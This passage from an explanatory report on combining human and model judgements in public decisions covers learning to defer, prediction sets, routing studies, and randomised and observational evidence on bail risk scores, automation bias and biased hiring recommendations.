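Here p(y) is the weight on the correct answer. The first term rewards weight on that answer, and the second, which applies only if the person was right, rewards weight on "defer". Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing the average loss produces the optimal rule if the model is flexible enough. For irregular wages, the ideal weights would be 47% on "defer", 37% on the likelier answer and 16% on the other, so the claim goes to a caseworker. For the foreign cases, they would be 38% on "defer" and 44% on the likelier answer, so the model decides.

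Simple models also benefit from learning to classify and to defer together. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly, and a model that can only draw a straight line through the data. If the model trains on all the cases, its line fits neither group well, but if it learns when to defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

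The early evidence has little bearing on real officials. Madras and colleagues tested their method on records of criminal defendants and of patients, but the "decision-makers" were other models with some extra information. In the criminal cases, that information included whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know. In one test they made the simulated judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its answers about younger defendants. The system learned to defer less often for that group, and the best versions were more accurate than either the judge or an ordinary model. When they gave the judge a strong racial bias, the system could counter it by deferring at different rates for each racial group. This made the whole system's error rates fairer, but a defendant's race could then affect whether a person decided the case.

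### Combining two judgements

An agency can use a formula to combine the caseworker's answer with the model's instead of choosing one. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, the caseworker is 90% sure of "yes", and the model gives "no" a 75% probability. Her odds are nine to one in favour, and the model's are three to one against. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 9 ÷ 3, or three to one in favour, which is a 75% chance of "yes".

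The formula needs those case-by-case confidence figures. With only the two answers and each judge's overall accuracy, it would give the more accurate judge's answer in every disagreement, so the result would be no more accurate than that judge alone. It also overstates the evidence if the judges' errors overlap. When the caseworker and the model are each 90% sure that Dana is ineligible, the formula returns almost 99%, even if both read the same wrong entry in the wage register.

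Combining the person's and the model's answers can help more when they are estimates of an amount. If the caseworker's estimate of someone's monthly income is €100 too high and the model's is €60 too low, the average is only €20 too high. The average differs from both estimates, so the limit min(Ω, R), which applies to a choice between two answers, does not apply to the gain from averaging.

### Prediction sets

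A model can also narrow the options and leave the final choice to a person. It produces a short list of plausible answers, called a prediction set, and the person must choose from it. Designers usually use a method called conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off so that the list contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. An employment office could use this method to cut twenty training courses to three, and an official who had met the jobseeker would choose among them.

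People are deliberately restricted to the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who may ignore the list need a good sense of when to do so. It cites a large experiment in which people had this freedom. They found a right answer that the list left out in fewer cases than they missed one that was on it.

In an image-labelling study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that people chose the right label more often when the system gave them a shorter list of options. But a shorter list is more likely to leave out the right answer, and an official who has to choose from the list then can't give that answer, even if they know it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with this kind of harm, in which a person would have been right without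 the system.

Designers can find by trial how many options to leave the person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they chose where to fight a wildfire. At each turn the system allowed only moves that scored within a set distance of the model's top-scoring move. A distance of zero left almost no choice, and a distance of one left every move open. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the model alone. This is complementarity, but it was shown in a game with a clear score.

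Prediction sets can also help some groups less than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) points out that if a model is less accurate for one group, that group needs longer lists for the right answer to appear equally often. Longer lists are less useful to the person choosing.

For a yes-or-no decision, the method is just deferral, because the model decides when the list contains one answer and the person decides when it contains both. If Dana's list contained only "refuse", her caseworker would be unable to pay her even after reading the letter.

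### Judging before seeing the model's view

Asking the caseworker for a decision before she sees the score protects the cases that make up Ω. Shi and colleagues compared people who answered questions alone with people who had help from a model. In one version, those with help saw the model's three leading answers in random order. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on the questions the model got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without help and only 20.6% with it. The same proportional drop in the worked example would cut Ω from 60 cases to about 34.

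The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences may explain part of the fall. They suggest judging first as a remedy but didn't test it. They also suggest a design in which people see the evidence a model has found but not its verdict.

Judging first takes the most staff time, because somebody has to work through every file. It also depends on people revising their first answer for good reasons, rather than defending it or giving way to the score. But it lets the agency calculate Ω and R from its record of the first answers, if it also has a reliable way of finding out who was right. The same record provides the values of m needed for learning to defer. A city could use this arrangement for a few months to find out whether one that takes less staff time would work.

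### Automating only favourable outcomes

Another way to divide the decision is to let software approve claims but allow only a person to refuse one. In the invented caseload of 1,000 claims from Dana's city, the software pays the 775 claims that score below 0.40, 10 of them wrongly. Caseworkers read the other 225 files, including Dana's, and 135 of those come from entitled people. If the software could also refuse claims that score 0.80 or above, caseworkers would have 49 fewer files to read, but nine entitled people would lose their allowance without anyone having read their files.

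Canada has partly automated the approval of visitor visas. In 2018 the immigration department began using a model to sort online applications from China and India, and it later extended the system to other countries. For the most routine applications, the software automatically finds the applicant eligible. An officer still checks for anything that bars the person from entering, such as a criminal record, before granting the visa, and only an officer can refuse an application.

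The design depends on wrong approvals doing little harm, which may not be true if the agency later demands its money back, as happened to parents in the Dutch childcare affair. It also depends on one person's approval taking nothing from another. A university with 100 places can't automate only its offers, because each automatic offer leaves one fewer place for applicants whose files no one has read yet.

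Applicants whom the software doesn't approve may also wait longer. If it learned what a routine case looks like from past officers' decisions, people those officers distrusted will tend to be in the slower queue. The rule guarantees that a caseworker will read the applications of the 135 entitled people, but caseworkers may still refuse many of them.

### Two tests of routing

Two studies from 2026 measured how much of the available gain a routing rule can capture. Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions, with answers from more than 420 members of the public and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They dropped one set of questions that was too easy for the model, used 40% of the rest to set the thresholds, and tested the rules on the remaining 952. Shi and colleagues used 3,957 questions and paired 416 people with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Both teams used the most common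 answer among several individuals as the people's answer to each question.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right, model wrong (Ω) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect selection | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Gain from the rules tested | at best +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average, across both models |

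Xu and colleagues captured less than a twentieth of the available gain with rules that left at least 93% of the questions to the model. Even that gain may be due to chance, because they estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% probability of detecting so small an effect.

In the Shi study, people and the model were almost equally good, which should have made the task easier. R was 15.5%, so a rule had to settle only about 55% of the disagreements correctly to beat the model. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing. For each, they reported the rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the results upward. Even so, the average result was slightly worse than that of people or the model alone, whichever was better.

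The rules failed mainly because the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to error. When one question that Sonnet answered correctly is compared with one it got wrong, its confidence was higher on the correct one 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini was 68%, and chance would give 50%. On Xu and colleagues' questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance.

People added more than a second model could. Perfect selection between Sonnet and Gemini would have reached only 74.9%, because the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. This fits the earlier finding that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

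None of these tasks was a decision about an individual. They tested skills such as factual knowledge, reading long texts and detecting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems, and the participants were members of the public, not trained officials. Ω might be much larger if a caseworker has a letter that the model can't read. But she would still need a rule that sends her the right files, and a letter missing from the model's input can't lower the model's confidence. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that complementarity has been hard to achieve in other settings too.

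### What breaks in practice

All the calculations so far need a correct answer for each past case, and agencies often don't have one. A court that jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back. An employer doesn't see how the people it rejected would have performed. Two experienced officials may disagree about whether Dana is entitled, because that is partly a question of law. If the city uses its caseworkers' past decisions as the correct answers, the caseworkers are right by definition, Ω can't be measured, and the system learns to imitate them, including their mistakes.

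The city could pay a senior panel to investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly. But with Ω at 6%, a sample of 500 would contain only about 30 cases in which the person was right and the model wrong, too few to learn much about what such cases have in common.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that complementarity measures performance on past cases and doesn't show an official whose judgment to trust in the current one. It is also a relative measure, so a team that is right 45% of the time achieves it if its members are each right only 40% of the time. Accuracy can rise overall while falling for one group of claimants, and a tiny gain counts as much as a large one, however much staff time it takes.

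A rule learned from last year's claims may also fail when a new law or a recession changes the caseload. Shi and colleagues saw something similar when they wrote routing instructions from the patterns in Xu and colleagues' data, such as a human advantage in spotting emotional manipulation. A language model that followed those instructions on the new questions did about one percentage point worse than using the AI's answers alone, a difference small enough to be chance. A recession could also send more claims to caseworkers. The loss function can penalize each deferral, but it doesn't limit their number, so if claims with irregular wages triple, caseworkers will have a third of the time for each and may no longer get 90% of them right.

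Deferral changes the work people do, and so may change their accuracy, which the standard mathematics treats as fixed. In the invented caseload, 10% of all claimants are ineligible, but among the 225 files that reach caseworkers under favourable-only automation the figure is 40%. Staff who spend all day on such files may become more suspicious of everyone, or may take a file's arrival as a sign that something is wrong with it. They also lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. But they may decide better if they have more time for each file. It is impossible to tell which effect is stronger from records made when staff handled every claim.

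The city could mix 5% of the automatically approved claims, unmarked, into the caseworkers' queue to see whether caseworkers now refuse ordinary claimants whom they would once have paid. This would add about 39 files for every 1,000 claims. It would be a slow check on the automatic payments, since it would turn up a wrong one only about once in every 2,000 claims.

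## Are joint decisions more accurate than those of a person or a model alone?

In many agencies, a model makes a recommendation and an official makes the final decision in every case. Whether this arrangement looks more accurate depends on whether it is compared with the official alone or the model alone. A caseworker who is right 80% of the time alone and 83% of the time with a model's help has improved. But if the model alone is right 85% of the time, the agency would make fewer mistakes by using only the model.

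### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Many had several versions, which gave 370 results in all. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

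Some experiments counted correct answers and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

g = (average score in one arrangement − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and a slight correction keeps small experiments from exaggerating the difference. In an invented test, people working alone get 70 of 100 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If their average rises to 76.4 with help from an AI system, *g* is 0.64. If the system alone gets 78.7 right, people with AI get 2.3 fewer right than the system, and *g* is −0.23. These two values of *g* are the main results of the meta-analysis. A positive figure in the table means that people with AI did better than the comparison.

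| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
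| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If the law requires a person to decide, these results suggest that a model will usually make that person more accurate. An agency free to choose would, on average, have done better to use people alone or AI alone, whichever was more accurate, than to combine them. Refusing a benefit or granting bail is a choice from a fixed set of answers, so the better results for creative tasks, such as writing or making images, give little reason to expect joint decisions to do better here.

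Whether combining a person and a model helped depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one study, similar participants used the same screen and an equally accurate AI system for two different tasks.

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

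In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also tend to recognise when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it tend to override the AI when it is right. The people judging hotel reviews gained 14 points with the system's help but would have gained 18 by accepting its every answer.

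The average is a poor guide to how joint decisions would perform in any particular office. Almost 98% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the task and the relative skill of the people and the AI explain only some of it. Few of the tasks resembled a decision about a benefit or a job. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

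All these experiments also predate current language models. If models now beat people at more tasks, more decisions will be of the kind where adding a person made the result worse. There is little newer evidence, and it is no more encouraging. In the language-model study by Shi and colleagues, people working with a model did no better than people alone, although earlier experiments usually found a gain.

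### The outcomes nobody sees

An experimenter knows which hotel reviews are fake, but a court can't know what the people it jails would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose a judge and a model each consider the same 1,000 defendants, and each would release 700.

| | Defendants | Missed court or arrested again |
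|---|---|---|
| Both would release | 600 | 80 |
| Only the judge would release | 100 | 25 |
| Only the model would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither would release | 200 | Unknown |

Of the 700 people the judge released, 105 missed court or were arrested again. The model would also release 100 people whom the judge jailed. It does better than the judge if fewer than 25 of those 100 would have missed court or been arrested again, and worse if more than 25 would have. The judge jailed all of them, so that number can't be observed. An analyst could look at released defendants with the same recorded facts and estimate that it is 15. But if the judge jailed some of the 100 because of something she saw in court that is not in the data, the real number might be 40, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model does better.

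In an influential 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the court assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient judges released some of the kinds of people whom strict judges jailed, and the records showed how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions. They chose bail because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. A sentencing judge may also want to punish or deter, so counting only new offences would not test her decisions fairly.

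They then simulated a court that followed a machine-learning model in every case. With the same number of people in jail, crime (measured mostly by missed court dates) would have been up to 24.7% lower. Or the court could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have achieved either result while also reducing racial disparities.

Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to jail low-risk people accused of something serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did. It probably learned their usual practice without copying their day-to-day inconsistency.

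These gains depend partly on what the researchers assumed about judges' aims. The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such errors improved results. Replacing all of their decisions improved or worsened results depending on how one weighed the harms of jail against those of crime.

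### A trial in Dane County

The simulation compared judges with a model that nobody could overrule. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested what happens when a judge sees a risk score but can ignore it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge (officially a court commissioner) received a score in only a randomly chosen half of the county's first bail hearings.

The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate a person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation to release the person without payment or to require cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to go free.

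Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. A false positive here was cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released without payment, and a false negative was release without payment followed by a new crime. The court never observes the false positives, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how much the score changes them. Because chance decides which hearings get the score, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Call that number *N*. With invented figures for 1,000 hearings in each half:

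| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime (false negatives) | 190 | 180 |
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 570 |
| Cash bail, would have stayed out of trouble (false positives) | N − 560 | N − 570 |
| All errors | N − 370 | N − 390 |

Nobody knows *N*, but subtracting one column from the other cancels it out. In this example the score prevents 20 errors per 1,000 hearings, whatever the judge's total number of errors. The method fails if the score affects defendants in some other way, for example if the judge tells them about it and they behave differently.

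The real score changed some decisions. In a preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) broke them down as follows.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both favour release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and score both favour cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge releases, score favours cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge requires cash bail, score favours release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
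| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it, and seeing it raised that by only about 5.6 percentage points. They required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. Seeing the recommendation seems to have had a larger effect on which defendants had to pay bail than on how many did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these changes made no significant difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors, either overall or separately among men, women, white people and non-white people. They describe the work as an illustration of their method on interim data, so it is not the trial's final result.

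They also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the score automatically, although the trial never did this. The court later learned whether the score was right if the judge released someone for whom the score favoured cash bail, but not if the judge demanded cash from someone for whom the score favoured release. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the score in the second group of cases.

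Using the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in missed new crimes. For non-white arrestees, it would also have led to significantly more errors in total. Judges were preferable to the score if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was preferable, and they did not show the score to be preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

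In the preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, the same short list of recorded facts that the score used. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. Much stronger models exist now, and Llama 3 had only those facts to work from, so its performance is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

The researchers also looked for a rule that would show judges the score only when it helped. The best rule showed it only for the few arrestees with high ratings on all three risks, and reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score. This gain from choosing between person and model case by case is small, like those in the routing studies.

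### Why the score made no difference

The trial's final results also showed no benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported that 28% of people were accused of new criminal activity when the judge had the score, and 27% when the judge did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Judges had clearly paid some attention to the score, though. Among people it rated five out of six for risk of new crime, 58% were released without payment when the judge did not have the score, and 45% when the judge did.

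Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, where people rated high and low risk for missing court missed it at fairly similar rates. The other is that bail itself had little effect, since they estimate that the kind of bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees.

If bail deters almost nobody, better bail decisions can't reduce crime much. But a weak deterrent wouldn't explain why the judges got no better at identifying who posed a risk, because Ben-Michael and colleagues measured errors by what people would have done if released without payment. A score that contained little useful information would explain both results.

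### Judges who overrule a better score

In another US court, most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation in each case. Judges often overrode the recommendation, releasing some people with high scores and jailing some with low ones.

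A judge may override because she predicts better than the score, or because she is simply more lenient than its designers. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

ΔM = (misconduct rate among people the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores)

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 144 of them (18%) commit misconduct. If only 125 (15.6%) of the 800 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, ΔM is the difference, 2.4 percentage points, and the judge's overrides have made her decisions less accurate. A lenient judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does would have a ΔM of zero.

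Some of the 800 people with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced. Suppose that, among defendants below a particular score, one judge releases 80% and sees 10% of them commit misconduct, and a more lenient judge releases 90% and sees 12%. Extending a line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%. The researchers used many judges and extended the line in several ways, which gave similar results.

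On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm alone, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. A judge with the score can therefore be more accurate than the score alone, but most judges in this city were not.

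The better judges had similar politics and years of experience to the others, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way. The difference in their performance seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing that another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail people with low scores.

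### Why one court's score beat its judges and another's did not

The quality of the score is one reason. In the mid-Atlantic city, the score predicted misconduct well, almost as well as a more complex model like the one in the Kleinberg study. The score in Dane County barely distinguished people who missed court from people who came back. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, for six pretrial instruments, a randomly chosen person who went on to commit misconduct had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not in 64% to 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Many courts therefore have a tool that provides some useful information, but not much.

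The threshold for recommending cash bail also affects the comparison, because a harsher rule produces more false positives even if it ranks people just as well. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences by holding the release rate constant, but Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations without adjusting the threshold. With a more lenient threshold, the Dane County score might have come closer to the judges' accuracy. It probably would not have easily outperformed them, because even its harsher recommendations did not clearly reduce false negatives.

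The two studies also measured the value of human judgement differently. The Dane County study tested whether a judge did better with the score than without it. The mid-Atlantic study compared judges who had the score against the score alone, and included no judges without it. Its judges might still have been more accurate than they would have been without the score, which would match the pattern in the meta-analysis.

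Getting judges to agree with a score more often does not necessarily improve outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. The increase in agreement was brief and covered only one kind of recommendation, but the result casts doubt on the idea that compliance alone would bring large gains.

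### What the reviewer knows

Research outside the courts also suggests that extra information helps only some of the people who have it. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees. In another study, doctors treating an irregular heartbeat departed from the guidelines in ways that measurable differences between patients did not justify. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

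In an experiment, professional radiologists who saw an algorithm's predictions did not make more accurate decisions on average unless they also received information about the patient's background. Dana's letter gives her caseworker the same kind of information, but it helps only if he weighs it correctly.

Differences in what people know may also explain why laboratory results transfer poorly to real offices. In a typical experiment on predicting crime, participants read a short summary of the same facts the algorithm uses. They have no private information to draw on, but they also avoid the distractions of a courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which ordinary people predicted crime almost as well as an algorithm, but the researchers told them after each prediction whether they had been right. Participants in later experiments did much worse without this feedback,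 which bail judges rarely get so quickly.

In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. In a different experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Field studies that compare outcomes before and after a court adopts a risk score show more favourable results than the Dane County trial. A review of 22 such observational studies found lower rates of imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a risk score may change its jail policy at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The Dane County trial avoided this problem through randomisation, but it tested only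 one tool in one place.

### When the effect changes with use

A caseworker may study scores carefully in her first week and accept them without thinking by her hundredth. She may also learn which scores to distrust, or see so many false alarms that she stops looking at the scores. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that a single before-and-after figure would combine. Suppose caseworkers with different histories have the following accuracy after six months.

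| History | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the model | 80% |
| Got the model today for the first time | 86% |
| Had the model for all six months | 82% |
| Had the model until today, when the city removed it | 76% |

The immediate effect is +6 points (86 − 80). The habituation effect, which comes from caseworkers getting used to the model, is −4 points (82 − 86). Together they give the global effect of +2 points (82 − 80), which a city would want to know before giving the model to everyone. The skilling effect, which compares caseworkers who have just lost the model with those who never had it, is −4 points (76 − 80), so using the model has made caseworkers less accurate without it.

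Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change. In a trial that shows the model's score in randomly chosen cases, as Dane County's did, the same judge might decide with the score in the morning and without it in the afternoon. If she learns from the score to give more weight to missed court dates, her afternoon decisions will change too, and the comparison will understate the score's effect. If she comes to rely on the score and judges less well without it, the comparison will overstate the benefit. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no sign that one case affected the next, but noted that its test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

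Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the four effects separately by giving some decision-makers access to the model throughout, giving others no access, and starting or stopping access for the rest at different times. This design needs many decision-makers, which a small court may not have.

Some effects of scores on courts have faded quickly. In Virginia, a sentencing score influenced judges less over time. One large Texas county introduced a bail score overnight, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5% while release without payment rose by 6.5%. Neither change lasted more than two months.

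## When do people follow the model, and when do they overrule it?

Judges in Dane County who saw the risk score departed from its recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Departing from the score can protect someone from a bad prediction, but it can also let a judge's prejudice affect a case where the prediction was good. An agency that relies on reviewers to catch a model's errors needs to know which happens more often and who is affected.

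### Deference, distrust and selective use

Dana's caseworker sees "refuse, 0.64" and has her former employer's letter in the same file. If he accepts the refusal without opening the letter, he shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists would call refusing Dana an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output. They distinguish this from an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a caseworker pays a low-scoring claim and overlooks a second job that the claimant mentions on the form. A caseworker who reads the letter, finds that it concerns a different job and refuses the claim does not show automation bias, because he has checked the output properly.

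He might also trust the model too little. Suppose he has caught the register's mistake three times this month and now pays people whom the model correctly marks as ineligible. This is called algorithm aversion. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its forecasts even though it still did better than the human alternative. They also cite a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues that found the opposite: lay people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than from a person. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) says that which tendency is stronger depends on the type of task and how much of it the machine does.

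People may follow advice that fits a stereotype and set aside advice that doesn't, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. In their experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits affair, did not find this pattern, perhaps because the affair had made officials more alert to discrimination.

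People defer to human advice too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 on judges who claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges won't necessarily exercise independent judgement if their court stops using an algorithm.

### Reviewers who pass errors on

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when a hiring tool favours one race. They analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two of the résumés belonged to white men and two to Black, Hispanic or Asian men, with names and club memberships that signalled race. Other participants had earlier rated these four men's work histories as similar in quality.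 The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so a participant who avoided him had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, the recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers set the recommendations themselves, and based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had preferred white candidates in a simulation. Some participants saw biases that matched common stereotypes, and others saw the reverse. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

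| Recommendations | How often the tool favoured white candidates | How often people chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted the complete bias slightly, but still followed it about nine times in ten.

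Distrusting the tool did little to protect people from its influence. In an exploratory analysis, people who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the tool recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference either. Participants also took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training, either before or after they saw the résumés. Taking the test first seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. This is only a trend, because the effect of task order varied significantly with the type of job but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

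Participants had unusually little reason to resist the recommendations. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could let the tool break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. They also saw only one round at each level of bias, and a single shortlist with two white names on it doesn't look biased. A recruiter who sees two hundred such shortlists might notice the pattern. But the researchers had excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because participants picked the unqualified candidate. In the remaining rounds, participants had read the résumés closely enough to reject him, so carelessness doesn't fully explain why they followed the tool.

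Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not address this problem. The experiment supports that claim for close calls, which may be common on a shortlist. It is much weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would follow a recommendation to reject someone who is clearly the best candidate. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier research has been inconsistent on whether people reduce or amplify an AI system's bias.

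Lee and colleagues report that human monitors in a 2024 study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova were *less* likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention was most needed. Adding a human made people more willing to use the automated system, but it also made the decisions less accurate. Perhaps the cases that were hard for the algorithm were also hard for the monitors. If so, people will feel most able to correct a model in the easy cases, where it needs the least correction.

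Advice can affect groups differently even when it improves predictions overall. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw a risk score made fewer false positive errors about both Black and white defendants. But according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the advice had a racially unequal effect on high-risk defendants. In a later experiment, Green and Chen found that a risk score could change how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. A judge who used to weigh the risk of a missed court date against the loss of a defendant's job may think mostly about the risk once she sees a score for it. Her decision could then move further from what the law requires, even if her prediction improves.

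### Reviewers who correct errors

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a model's mistakes comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation). A model gives the screener a risk score for the family.

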